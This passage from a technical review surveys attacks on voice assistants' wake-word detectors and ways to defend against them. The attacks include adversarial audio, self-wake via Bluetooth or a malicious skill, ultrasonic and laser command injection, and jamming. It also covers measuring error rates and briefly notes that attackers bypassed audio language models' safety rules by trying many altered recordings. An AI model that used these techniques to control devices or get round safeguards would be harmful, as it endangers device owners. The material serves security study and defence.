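Recent experiments test these explanations on newer speech recognisers. Most noise attacks computed on Whisper-small transferred poorly to two recognisers with different designs in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. The researchers therefore altered the speech itself. An encoder E turned a recording x into a description of its sounds, the attack changed that description by δ, and a vocoder V, a program that generates speech, turned the result back into audio:

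altered speech = V(E(x) + δ)

This speech caused word error rates of 40% and 42% on the two other recognisers. The result supports the idea that attacks on shared speech features transfer better than exact patterns of noise. But the method has to process the whole recording, so it can't suppress a wake word that somebody is about to say aloud. It would be more practical in a false-wake attack, where the attacker controls the entire sound.

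The noise in *TransferBreaker* suits suppression better because it is added to the speech. Nafez and colleagues kept it at least 27 decibels quieter than the voice, and the attack worked on speech in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. But they computed new noise for each recording, which is just as impractical against live speech.

Their result would matter most for a manufacturer that builds its wake-word detector from a public speech model, as Kim and colleagues did in their research. An attacker could then start with most of the detector's original weights instead of an emulated model or a substitute. Amazon's published detectors don't appear to share weights with any public model, so the high rate of transfer in *TransferBreaker* may not apply to an Echo.

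Sun and colleagues' *DUAP* comes closer to a commercial test, since its single perturbation disrupted three vendors' transcription services. However, those services received the audio as files, and success against them may mean little for a device. In the *Devil's Whisper* retest, an attack that fooled Google's service ten times out of ten never fooled a Google Home.

Other recent work targets language models that accept audio directly. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) cites attackers who got past such models' safety rules by trying many altered versions of a recording, without access to the model's weights. Unlike a wake-word detector, these models give a detailed answer to every query.

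## Waking or silencing an assistant without attacking its model

An attacker who only wants to wake a smart speaker can avoid the problem of transfer by playing a recording of the wake word. *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues* (2018) notes that these systems accept commands from loudspeakers and headphones as well as people, so an attacker could hide a command in an online video. The detector works correctly in such a replay attack, because the sound contains its wake word. The difficulty is getting the sound to the microphone without anyone noticing.

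A clear recording of the wake word scores about as high as a person saying it, so any threshold that rejects one also rejects the other. Raising the toy detector's threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 would cut a recording's chance of waking it from 93% to 69%, but the owner's chance would fall by the same amount. An attacker who played the recording three times would still have a 97% chance of waking it at least once, if the attempts were independent.

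The simplest way to avoid notice is to play the recording from somewhere else. *BarrierBypass* (2023) examines how an attacker could send ordinary spoken commands to a device on the other side of a physical barrier. Other researchers have used the victim's own speaker, ultrasound or laser light.

### An Echo that wakes itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa Versus Alexa*, made an Echo Dot play its own wake word and then obey the command that followed. They found two ways to do this:

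- **Bluetooth:** someone with brief access to the home pairs a phone or laptop with the Echo. This takes about 25 seconds and no PIN, and the device can reconnect days later.
- **Internet radio:** the owner opens a malicious skill (an app for Alexa) that plays the attacker's station. The attacker can then send commands to many Echos at once.

Both depend on how the Echo reacts to its wake word. It turns down Bluetooth and radio audio but keeps playing it, so the command can still reach the microphones. But it pauses a sound clip played by an ordinary skill, which cuts off the command.

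The group tested a third-generation Echo Dot at half volume in three places: in the open, near a wall, and in a small space with at least two obstacles within 8 centimetres. A speech synthesiser read the commands in ten voices, and the group played each command about 12 times per place. These are the success rates for the best voice, which the group rounded up to the next 10%:

| Spoken text | In the open | Near a wall | Small space |
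|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "What time is it?" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Turn off the light" | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| "Call mom" | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Call to a ten-digit number | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same call at full volume | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The wake word worked almost every time, but longer commands failed because the Echo turned the volume down before they had finished. The last row shows the results when the group used a flaw in Bluetooth mode that kept the volume up. With the same flaw, they switched lights off in 14 of 15 attempts, dialled the right number in 11 of 15 and bought something on Amazon in all five. The 99% success rate in the paper's abstract applies only when the Echo is in a small space and this flaw is used. Keeping an Echo in such a space is common, though, and 10 of the 18 owners in the group's survey did so.

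In three households, everyone in the same room noticed the commands, but nobody beyond the adjacent rooms did. An attacker would have to wait until the residents were out or asleep, but could attack from outside, because the group controlled the Echo from up to 8 metres away, through two walls.

To make the commands less obvious, Esposito and colleagues tried songs with commands hidden by the published *Devil's Whisper* software. These songs were far less reliable than plain speech. When the Echo played them itself, at most 16% woke it and at most 2% made it carry out the command.

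The songs woke the Echo much more often when played from a separate source close to it, but only after the group raised a setting that controls the strength of the added noise. At the default setting of 5,000, 3% of the songs woke the Echo, compared with 83.5% at 5,500. This may help explain why none of the ten *Devil's Whisper* clips in Wang and colleagues' retest worked on an Echo, since ten failures would be unsurprising if those clips were made at the default setting.

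### Why echo cancellation didn't prevent it

In the tests, echo cancellation left enough of an Echo's own "Alexa" in the microphone signal to wake the device. Commands usually worked best in the small space, which the group attributed to reflections from nearby objects. Reflections make the sound at the microphones stronger and harder to predict and subtract. If the Echo Dot lowers its threshold while playing audio, as the older Echo in Schönherr's study did, that would help the attack too.

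Some voices stopped working after many plays in a short time. They worked again after a few minutes' rest, or once the group had moved the Echo. The group suspected a defence against replayed recordings, and got around the problem by slightly changing the pitch. An echo canceller that gradually adapts to a room's echoes could also explain this, since moving the Echo would change those echoes but shouldn't affect a check for repeated recordings.

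Patents cited by the group describe two ways for a device to detect a wake word that it played itself. The device can run a wake-word detector on the audio it is about to play and ignore any wake word it finds there. It can also check where the sound comes from, since a word from its own loudspeaker reaches the microphones from several directions. The group couldn't establish whether the Echo Dot used either method. Stored fingerprints of advertisements wouldn't help, because they match only known recordings.

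Google's speakers may resist these attacks better. For *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself*, the technology site HotHardware tried similar tricks on Google Home and Nest devices and could only switch some lights on and off. The test was informal and reported no success rates.

### What Amazon fixed

The group reported the problem to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated it medium severity. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), gives it a critical score of 9.8 out of 10.

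In March 2022, Amazon told the news site Threatpost that it had fixed the "remote self-wake issue with Alexa Skills" caused by long silences. The group had used such silences to keep a malicious skill open for more than an hour while the skill posed as Alexa. In the household tests, it intercepted all 41 of the users' requests.

Amazon didn't mention Bluetooth in its statement. An Ars Technica article from the same month, *Attackers can force Amazon Echos to hack themselves with self-issued commands* (2022), reported that Amazon's patches had stopped the radio attack in its published form but that the other versions still worked.

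### Ultrasound that turns into speech

People can't hear sound above about 20 kilohertz, and a microphone in a phone or smart speaker is supposed to ignore it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used the fact that a real microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to the sound s that reaches it. The output also contains a small squared part:

output = A · s + B · s²

Squaring a mixture of two tones produces new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 25 and 27 kilohertz, both inaudible, therefore create a 2-kilohertz tone inside the microphone. In the same way, an attacker can shift a recording of "Alexa" into the ultrasonic range, and the microphone will shift part of it back. The device's filters remove the ultrasound only after the audible copy has formed.

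The group tested 16 kinds of product and woke every one that had a wake word. The greatest distance at which this worked was 165 centimetres for an Echo, 164 for an Apple Watch, 110 for an iPhone 4s and only 2 for an iPhone 6 Plus. The three Apple products all listened for "Hey Siri", so the large differences between them probably come mainly from the hardware.

The wake word also withstood noise better than the other parts of the attack. In simulated street noise of 75 to 85 decibels, "Hey Siri" still woke the watch nine times in ten, while "turn on airplane mode" worked three times in ten. Siri's check of the owner's voice gave partial protection. After the group trained an iPhone on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 others could wake it.

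Later work increased the range. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports reaching an Echo from more than two metres and an Android phone from more than three. Raising the power alone doesn't work, because the attacker's loudspeaker then distorts the signal too and produces audible speech. Roy and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the signal among 61 small loudspeakers. According to *Inaudible voice commands* (2018), a summary of their paper, they tested 984 commands on an Echo and succeeded from up to 7.6 metres. Ultrasound can also travel through a solid surface, and *SUAD* reports waking six smartphones this way more than 89.8% of the time.

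Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, used frequencies between 16 and 20 kilohertz, which ordinary phones and televisions can play, so the attack needs no special loudspeaker. The sound can attack the device that plays it or another one nearby. Videos on the project's website, *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (2023), show an iPhone waking an Echo Dot and a sound sent through a Zoom meeting attacking a phone. The videos show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. "Inaudible" is too strong, since children can hear frequencies between 18 and 20 kilohertz, which is why Zhang and colleagues had avoided them.

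Better microphones could solve the problem. TechSpot's *New ultrasonic attacks can issue malicious commands to voice assistants* reports that, of the 17 devices in the 2023 study, only the iPhone 6 Plus resisted both forms of the attack. *DolphinAttack* could wake that phone only from 2 centimetres. On other hardware, software can look for signs of ultrasound. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes EarArray, which detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy by using the faster fading of ultrasound with distance compared with audible sound.

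### Laser light

In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) woke assistants with a laser instead of sound. They aimed the laser at the microphone and varied its brightness in step with a recording. The light creates a current in the microphone's chip and probably also makes its membrane vibrate, so the device receives the recording as if somebody had played it aloud.

The researchers tested 17 products and counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised each of several full commands three times in a row. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, they controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of their corridor. They also controlled a Google Home from 75 metres away through a closed double-glazed window. Phones needed more power, and even at 60 milliwatts the attack worked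 only from 5 to 10 metres.

These distances probably understate the range for the wake word alone, since a device that woke but misheard the command counted as a failure. On a Facebook Portal Mini, commands starting with "Hey Portal" needed six times as much laser power as those starting with "Alexa". The wake-word detectors may differ that much, but since misheard commands counted as failures here too, Facebook's system may just have been worse at recognising the commands.

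Sugawara and colleagues found that, on phones and tablets, Apple and Google checked the owner's voice only in the wake word. An attacker who said "Hey Siri" in a matching voice could then give a command in any voice. For each of the four devices they tested, one of 18 synthetic English voices was close enough to the owner's to pass the check.

Aiming the light at one microphone was enough, although every device had several. A person's voice would reach them all, so a device could reject a wake word that only one microphone picks up. The project's website, Light Commands, recommends comparing the microphones' signals in this way or adding a barrier that keeps light away from the microphone.

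Vendors' early changes mostly limited what an intruder could do after waking the device. In a talk also titled *Light Commands*, Rampazzi and Cyr (2020) listed stronger authorisation and limits on guessing PINs, but said that assistants were still vulnerable through a single microphone. In Dark Reading's *Alexa, Disarm the Victim's Home Security System*, Rampazzi said that newer devices had a cover over the microphone, which makes it harder to hit, but the researchers didn't know whether their attack was the reason.

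### Jamming the wake word

Silencing an assistant doesn't require an attack on its model either, because loud noise can drown out the wake word. Ultrasound can do this without people in the room hearing anything. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) explains that the same microphone flaw that turns ultrasound into speech can turn it into noise that covers their voices in the recording.

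Researchers developed these jammers mainly to keep conversations from being recorded. A jammer can leave blind spots where microphones still work. *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) describes a bracelet with several ultrasonic transmitters that covers a larger area. It also describes MicShield, which blocks private speech but lets preset voice commands through. An attacker could do the opposite and block only the wake word, or combine jamming with a false command. Esposito and colleagues cite Lyexa, an attack in which a device near the smart speaker jams the user's request and adds an inaudible one.

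As with the 2019 music, lowering the threshold would recover only the wake words that score just below the current one. If the noise covers the word completely, a threshold low enough to accept the word would also accept the noise alone.

Jamming with plain noise requires no knowledge of the detector, so it is the right comparison for a computed suppression attack, which is of interest only if it works at levels where plain noise fails. Researchers can measure the computed sound's advantage by finding how loud each sound must be to cause the same miss rate. If white noise causes 50% misses when it is 5 decibels quieter than the voice, and a computed sound does so when it is 25 decibels quieter, the computed sound has a 20-decibel advantage. Testing both at one high volume could hide this difference, because the detector might miss every word either way.

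This comparison is incomplete for the 2019 music. The control sounds were all guitar-like notes and tunes, which leave gaps between their frequencies. White noise covers the whole range and might have suppressed more wake words at 70 dBA. The result at 40 dBA is stronger evidence, because the music still suppressed wake words when it was about 30 decibels quieter than the voice. In Wang and colleagues' tests on other assistants, white noise only 15 decibels quieter than the voice caused no trouble.

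Ultrasonic jamming is also harder to notice than the music, which people in the room could hear. But the music needs only an ordinary loudspeaker, while jamming needs ultrasonic transmitters that reach the device's microphones.

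## What an attack costs in missed wake words and false alarms

Researchers have measured attacks on real products in different ways. Li's group counted missed wake words and calculated F1, the LeakyPick team counted how many of ten plays woke the device, and the *Devil's Whisper* team counted completed commands. These results don't include an attack's effect on both missed wake words and false alarms, or how much one error would rise if a vendor changed the threshold to reverse an increase in the other. The toy detector can be used to compare both kinds of attack on one scale.

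### Lowering the wake word's score

Suppose an attacker's music lowers the toy detector's average wake-word score from 5 to 3 and leaves the background scores alone. At a threshold of 3.5, misses rise from 6.7% to 69%. The vendor can lower the threshold to compensate:

| Threshold | Misses without the music | Misses with the music | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6.7% | 69% | 0.84 |
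| 3.0 | 2.3% | 50% | 4.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 22 |
| 2.0 | 0.13% | 16% | 82 |
| 1.5 | 0.02% | 6.7% | 240 |

To get back to 6.7%, the threshold has to be lowered to 1.5, and the detector then wakes by mistake every 15 seconds. The vendor doesn't know when somebody will play the music, so the lower threshold would have to apply all day. It would cause nearly 5,800 false wakes in 24 hours, even if the attack lasted only a few minutes.

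A vendor who weighed missed wake words against false alarms would therefore barely lower the detection threshold. The term-weighted value from the survey by López-Espejo and colleagues penalises false alarms heavily. By that measure, the toy detector's best threshold would fall only from 3.88 to 3.80 if the music played all the time, and the detector would still miss 79% of wake words.

### Moving along the curve or moving the curve

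A detector's miss rate can rise from 6.7% to 69% without the detector becoming worse. The vendor could cause the same rise in a quiet room by raising the threshold from 3.5 to 5.5. False alarms would fall from 0.84 an hour to about one in 20 months, and lowering the threshold again would restore the old error rates. On the DET plot, the detector would only have moved along its line, x + y = −5.

The music moves the line itself to x + y = −3. No threshold on the new line gives both 6.7% misses and 0.84 false alarms an hour.

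Martin and colleagues mark the threshold a system uses with an asterisk on its curve. A suppression attack moves this mark straight up, because misses increase while the background scores stay the same. Their plots usually stop at error rates of 50%, so the attacked toy detector would fall outside them. They extended both axes past 50% for one difficult speech-recognition task, and a plot of a strong attack needs the same extension.

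An attack may also affect some voices more than others, which spreads out the wake-word scores. If the average falls to 3 and the standard deviation doubles to 2, the toy detector misses 60% of wake words at a threshold of 3.5. Bringing the miss rate back to 6.7% requires a threshold of 0, at which half of all background decisions are false alarms, or 1,800 an hour. This attack causes fewer misses than the previous one at the original threshold, but undoing it causes far more false alarms, so a vendor who could change the threshold would rank the two attacks wrongly by comparing miss rates alone.

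The same arithmetic can roughly estimate how far the attack lowered the real Echo's scores. With the laptop 7.7 feet away, the Echo missed about 2% of wake words during ordinary sounds and 84% during equally loud adversarial music. If its scores follow bell curves of constant width, the music lowered them by about three standard deviations, compared with two in the toy example. To compensate for a drop of three, the toy detector would have to lower its threshold to 0.5, which would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The Echo's false-alarm rate after the same adjustment could be very different, because nobody has published its scores during the attack.

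### Sounds that score almost as high as the wake word

A false-wake attack leaves the wake word's scores alone and adds a new kind of background sound. Suppose the attacker's sounds score 4 on average, one standard deviation less than the wake word:

| Threshold | Crafted sounds accepted | Wake words missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 69% | 6.7% |
| 4.0 | 50% | 16% |
| 4.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 5.0 | 16% | 50% |
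| 5.5 | 6.7% | 69% |

To reduce the crafted sounds' success rate from 69% to 6.7%, the vendor would have to let the share of missed wake words rise from 6.7% to 69%. Even then, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 50% chance of waking the device at least once.

Defending against the attack causes fewer misses if the attacker always plays the same recording, because its scores vary less than those of many people saying a word. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the recording would succeed 95% of the time at a threshold of 3.5. Raising the threshold to 4.45 would cut that to 6.7%, but the detector would then miss 29% of real wake words, which is still more than most owners would put up with.

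This attack doesn't change the detector's ordinary DET curve, because wake words and everyday sounds still get the same scores. The crafted sounds need a separate curve, with the share of plays accepted on the horizontal axis. For the toy detector with equal spreads, that curve is the line x + y = −1, which is not far from guessing.

An hourly rate is the wrong measure for these sounds because the attacker decides how often to play them. At a threshold of 3.5, playing one once a day adds an average of 0.69 false wakes to the 20 that the toy detector already produces each day, so the attack would barely show in the daily total.

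### The areas in the students' report

The area under the ROC curve is a poor measure of this kind of damage. The suppression attack on the toy detector reduces the area only from 0.9998 to 0.983, yet under attack the detector misses 69% of wake words at the vendor's threshold.

The spring 2019 course report on *Adversarial Music* contains much larger drops for the emulated model:

| Sound added to the files | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area under the curve |
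|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.997 |
| Free noise | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.223 |
| Music | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Both attacks pushed the area under the curve below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so background audio usually scored higher than the wake word. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the wake word's average score would have fallen from 3.9 standard deviations above the background's to 1.1 below it with the noise and 1.5 below it with the music.

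The area also limits what any threshold could achieve, whatever the shape of the curve. Lowering the threshold never reduces the share of wake words accepted, so an ROC curve never falls from left to right. The area to the right of an operating point must therefore be at least the curve's height there times the remaining width, which gives

share of wake words accepted ≤ area / (1 − false-alarm rate)

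At a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision, the copy could accept at most 15% of wake words during the music and 23% during the noise, which leaves no useful threshold. In the toy example, the vendor still had thresholds to choose from, though they were all bad.

This conclusion depends on what the students meant by "AUC", which they didn't define. López-Espejo and colleagues use the abbreviation for the areas under ROC, DET, precision-recall and F-score curves. The value of 0.997 without an attack rules out a DET curve, where smaller is better, but would suit a precision-recall curve. The area that random guessing gives under a precision-recall curve depends on the proportion of wake words in the test, so 0.15 might not mean a reversed ranking.

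The areas also describe only the copy, tested on files. The report's abstract uses another measure, "recognition accuracy", which falls from 86% to 12%. The 12% matches the precision during the music, but the 86% isn't in the table.

### Why F1 can mislead

The published *Adversarial Music* paper uses F1 because "detection and false alarms are equally damaging". F1 does count one false alarm as heavily as one miss. However, the number of false alarms depends on how much other audio the researchers play, which they can choose freely. These are the toy detector's results at a threshold of 3.5 in a test with 100 wake words:

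| Background audio in the test | F1 without the attack | F1 with the suppression attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| 24 hours | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 1 week | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Every row uses the same detector and attack. Without the attack, the detector scores only slightly better when tested with a week of audio than it does under attack when tested with an hour.

F1 also doesn't distinguish suppression from false wakes. An F1 of 0.11 could come from a detector that accepts six of 100 wake words and never wakes by mistake, or from one that accepts all 100 but also wakes about 1,600 times when nobody has called it.

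Precision and recall together can be used to calculate false alarms per wake word, which F1 alone cannot. In the students' table, they imply 0.02 false alarms per wake word in the test without an attack, 0.46 with the noise and 0.73 with the music. If the test files were otherwise the same, the music made the copy's false alarms about 37 times as frequent.

The choice of negative examples matters as much as their number. On the ordinary test set in *FakeWake* (2021), the open-source detector Precise had no false positives for "Alexa", but it accepted almost 23% of the words in the dictionary test. The reported percentages fit an ordinary set of about 73 wake words and 80 other sounds. Precise's F1 on that set would be 0.96, but counting the dictionary words as negatives too would reduce it to 0.01.

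A dictionary read aloud isn't representative of the audio a detector picks up at home, so 0.01 is no more the "true" F1 than 0.96. The two tests measure different things, so a single score can't summarize both.

### One point from a closed product

Anyone with a detector's scores can try every threshold and draw the whole detection-error curve. The buyer of a closed speaker gets only a yes or no for each sound, so each setting of the device gives one operating point. To estimate that point, the buyer has to play many wake words for the miss rate and many hours of other audio for the false-alarm rate.

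If an outside sound causes more misses while the detector's setting stays the same, the detection-error curve has probably moved, but one point on the curve doesn't show how far the scores fell.

A speaker with adjustable sensitivity, such as Google's, would allow a better test, because researchers could repeat an attack at each level to get several points on both curves. Schönherr and colleagues tested only the default level. The Echo's two thresholds are less helpful because the music or call that triggers the lower one can also change the scores, so the two results may not lie on the same curve.

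### How long a test has to run

A test with no false alarms only sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If false alarms occur independently at an average of r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. T hours without a false alarm therefore rule out rates above about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence.

The Baidu speaker in Schönherr's chamber had no accidental triggers in 312 hours of English audio. That puts its rate below about 0.01 an hour, or one every 104 hours. The researchers played the recordings twice, but repeating the same speech doesn't provide a new sample, so the limit should be based on 312 hours, not 624.

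The limit also applies only to the kind of audio in the test. Baidu's speaker, which was listening for a Chinese phrase, had two accidental triggers in 24 hours of a Chinese television series, or about 0.08 an hour. That is about eight times the limit from the English recordings. The same is true of the ordinary test of Precise. No false positives among 80 sounds would put the rate below about 4%, but the detector accepted a far larger share of the dictionary.

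Short tests prove very little about false-alarm rates. None of the 11 speakers in the chamber reacted to about six hours of environmental noise, but that only limits each speaker's rate to 0.5 false alarms an hour, which is no better than the usual working level for a detector. If an Echo doesn't wake by mistake during ten minutes of adversarial music, its rate could still be as high as 18 an hour.

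To support a claim of less than one false alarm a week, a device has to run for three weeks without any. Measuring the rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) lists a "Rule of 3" and a "Rule of 30" under test size. A count of 30 has a standard error of √30, or about 5.5, so the true rate lies within about 30% of the measured one, with 90% confidence. The toy detector would produce 30 false alarms in 36 hours at a threshold of 3.5 and in 11 days at 4.0. A detector with one false alarm a week would need 30 weeks of audio.

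These calculations assume that errors are independent, but a television character called Alexis can cause dozens of false alarms in one series. Researchers can allow for this by treating each programme or person as one unit when they calculate the interval.

### What a sound report contains

Researchers already draw DET curves for detectors that aren't under attack. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) includes them because the equal error rate is a single value. *SELMA* (2025) uses them to compare voice-assistant models. One model detects the trigger phrase better than its baseline at every operating point, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect which of the two is better.

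A report on a suppression attack needs at least three curves on the same axes: one without added sound, one with an ordinary sound and one with the attack. The two sounds should be equally loud at the device's microphones. The horizontal axis should show actual false alarms per hour, measured while each sound is playing, because multiples of an undisclosed number don't show what an owner would experience. If the device is closed, researchers can plot single points instead of curves.

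They should also fix the threshold before the attack, as Kim and colleagues did before their final test. Choosing it on attacked audio would assume that the vendor knew in advance exactly what the attacker would play.

The rules for counting detections also need to be stated. Kim and colleagues accepted a detection only if it came between the start of the wake word and half a second after its end. They counted a new event only after the score had dropped below the threshold and at least a second had passed since the last detection. These rules matter more under attack. If a sound causes 240 false wakes an hour and each wake word leaves a window of 1.5 seconds, about one wake word in ten will appear to be detected by coincidence. A sound that holds the score above the threshold for a minute counts as a single false alarm.

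For false-wake attacks, crafted and confusable sounds belong in a separate test. *GraphemeAug* (2025), a study of training with artificial near-misses, kept four sets apart:

- 61,736 recordings of people saying the wake word
- 20,190 ordinary negative recordings
- 3,779 recordings of confusable words and phrases that users might plausibly say
- 9,595 synthetic phrases, each three edits away from the wake word

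Separate results let a reader see whether a detector does well on everyday speech but badly on near-misses. The sets are also large enough to measure low error rates. If a detector made no errors on the 3,779 confusable recordings, that would put its error rate on them below 0.08%.

Researchers should report an interval with every rate and say which comparisons they planned. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) does both for models that distinguish synthetic speech from real. In its one preregistered comparison, special training cut the equal error rate under attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, a fall of 7.1 points (interval 4.5 to 10.2). The researchers labelled the other comparisons exploratory because they had chosen some settings after seeing the test results. In one of these, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 7.4% when they retrained the model from new random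 starting points. Li's group ran a similar risk when it tried three loudspeakers and reported only the best.

Mansfield and Wayman distinguish tests on a fixed collection of recordings, tests of a complete system in a simulated setting, and tests in real use. Fixed recordings give repeatable results but leave out the room and the device's microphones. The Echo trials used a simulated setting. A test in real use would run the attack in ordinary households for weeks, and it would be hard to know afterwards whether somebody had said the wake word.

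A report on a commercial product should give the model, the software version and the test date. Schönherr and colleagues list the version for all 11 smart speakers and warn that updates could change their results. Li's group gives neither the Echo's model nor its software version, so anyone who repeats the test and gets a different miss rate can't tell whether Amazon changed the detector or the original result was wrong.

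## Defences and what they cost

Since changing the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, a useful defence has to lower the DET curve or block sounds that the curve doesn't cover. Cloud verification and stored fingerprints of advertisements already do some of this. Vendors can also train the detector differently, choose another wake word, check each wake before answering, or process the sound before the detector scores it. Each of these has drawbacks, and researchers have tested several of them only on speech recognisers.

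### Training on misspelled wake words

The FakeWake team retrained an open detector on fuzzy words that it had found by playing sounds to smart speakers. *GraphemeAug*, a Google DeepMind method, creates hard negatives from the spelling of the wake word, so it doesn't require such a search. It adds a letter, deletes one, or swaps a vowel for another vowel or a consonant for another consonant. One edit turns "Hey Google" into "Hey Poogle" or "He Google", and three can produce "Hevy Gologlu".

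A speech synthesiser then says the edited phrases. It starts from a real recording such as "Hey Indy, what's the weather?" and imitates the speaker's voice and rhythm while replacing "Hey Indy" with the new phrase. After adding simulated rooms and noise, the researchers had 195 million examples with the wake word and 195 million without it. They trained a detector with about 320,000 parameters, then trained other versions in which confusable phrases replaced a tenth of the negative examples. These are the areas under the ROC curve:

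| Phrases added in training | Ordinary speech | Synthetic phrases with three edits | Real recordings of confusable phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.65% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Three edits from the wake word | 99.63% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| One edit from the wake word | 99.61% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| The same phrases as in the last column | 99.57% | 91.7% | 99.0% |

On synthetic phrases, the training raised the area from 96.9% to 98.8%, recovering 1.9 of the 3.1 points missing from a perfect score. This is the 61% improvement in the paper's abstract. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to miss 5% of wake words would accept 6% of these phrases instead of 16%. The area for ordinary speech fell by 0.02 points, too little to matter given how much the results varied during training.

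As the last row shows, training on 3,779 phrases that people might plausibly say made the detector good at rejecting those phrases but much worse than before at rejecting the synthetic ones. A vendor that retrains only on the fuzzy words from one search could therefore make its detector better at rejecting those words but more likely to accept others. Variety helped, and detectors trained on 10,000 different edited phrases did much better than those trained on ten.

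This defence adds work to training but not to what the device runs. It could still increase misses, because "He Google" is close to what a hurried owner might say. The researchers warn that phrases with too few edits can sound almost identical to the wake word. They don't report false alarms per hour, and they didn't test sounds computed from the detector's gradients.

### Choosing a wake word

Some wake words are harder to detect reliably than others, however good the training is. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings*, a 2024 paper from Apple, explains this with a thought experiment. Every English speaker records either "crater" or "creator", and someone looks for pairs of identical recordings, one of each word. If 20 recordings contain four such pairs, the similarity of the words is 4/20, or 0.2. Any detector must get one recording in each pair wrong, so the lowest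 error rate it could achieve is also 20%.

Since nobody can run this experiment, a neural network estimates the result. It represents each word as a point in a space where similar-sounding words lie close together. For two words a distance d apart, the estimate is

similarity ≈ ½ · exp(−d² / 8σ²)

where σ measures how widely recordings of one word scatter around its point. The formula gives 30% at a distance of 2σ and 6.8% at 4σ. These are upper limits, and the exact values for bell curves are 16% and 2.3%, so the method is better at ranking words than at predicting error rates.

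The method rates a possible wake word by adding up the word's similarity to every other word, giving common words more weight. "Anne" is a poor choice because it sounds like "and", while "Anastasia" is safer. Of five candidates, "Kitt" was the easiest to confuse with other words, followed by "Mother", "Tee One Thousand", "Threepio" and "Computer". Two of them swapped ranks at some settings when the calculation used a network trained on different recordings.

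The paper doesn't compare the ranking with a real detector's errors. Schönherr's four Echo Dots would allow such a test, since they listened for different wake words in the same audio. The method also leaves out conversations that contain the wake word itself, so "Computer" gets no penalty for being a word people often say without calling a device.

A better wake word needs no extra computation and causes no delay. But owners would have to learn it, and an attacker could still play a recording of it.

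### Letting owners change the threshold

On its help page, Google advises owners to make a speaker less sensitive if it often wakes without being called, and more sensitive if it often fails to respond. According to 9to5Google, the setting is a slider with five steps. Each step is a different operating point on the same DET curve.

Google applies the setting to everyone who uses the device, so a change can cause more additional misses for another user than for the person who made it. Suppose the toy detector gives an adult's wake words an average score of 5 and a child's an average of 4. Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 increases the adult's misses from 6.7% to 16%, and the child's from 31% to 50%.

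The sensitivity slider offers little protection against an attacker, because a stricter setting stops only sounds that barely wake the speaker, such as the words in the LeakyPick test that woke it in two of ten plays. Google tells owners that updates may change a device's sensitivity, so researchers who repeat a test later can't assume that the same slider setting gives the same threshold.

James (2026), in *Stop Accidentally Triggering Siri By Changing These Accessibility Settings*, recommends that owners of Apple devices change their accessibility settings if Siri activates too often.

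### Checking the voice and the request

A device can use speaker verification to check who said the wake word before it responds. This should reject most voices on television. In tests by Wang and colleagues, cloned voices never woke Siri or Bixby, but in both the laser and ultrasound experiments, some synthetic voices passed as the owner's.

The owner's wake words also have to pass the check. If the toy detector misses 6.7% of them and the voice check rejects 3% of the rest, 9.5% fail in total. The device also has to store a description of the owner's voice, and guests can't use the assistant. Speaker verification therefore suits a phone better than a smart speaker shared by a household. It doesn't protect against suppression, and a sound that distorts the wake word may also make the voice harder to recognise.

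*Not All Speech Is Intent*, a September 2026 paper by Samsung researchers, describes a check that runs after the speech recogniser has produced a transcript. A language model judges whether the user meant to call the assistant, using the words along with information such as the background noise, the speaking speed and the app in use.

The system also uses the user's reaction as feedback. If the user says "stop" or ignores the answer, the system treats the wake as false. If the user repeats a blocked request, it treats the block as a mistake. It stores a short description of the circumstances and gives this to the language model when the model evaluates later requests.

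The researchers tested the system on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,309 as false wakes. The system blocked a request if the language model's confidence that the wake was false reached a set level. These are the results with and without the memory of past mistakes, where the genuine requests are the 2,258 that had noise or some other problem:

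| Confidence required | False wakes blocked without memory | False wakes blocked with memory | Genuine requests blocked without memory | Genuine requests blocked with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% | 43% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 41% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 18% | 0.2% | 3% |

Memory reduced both errors only at the 0.90 level. At the other two levels it reduced one and increased the other, as a change of threshold would. But memory also seems to have moved the detection-error curve. By interpolation between the first two rows, a system without memory that blocked 43% of false wakes would also block about 17% of genuine requests, compared with 7% for the system with memory.

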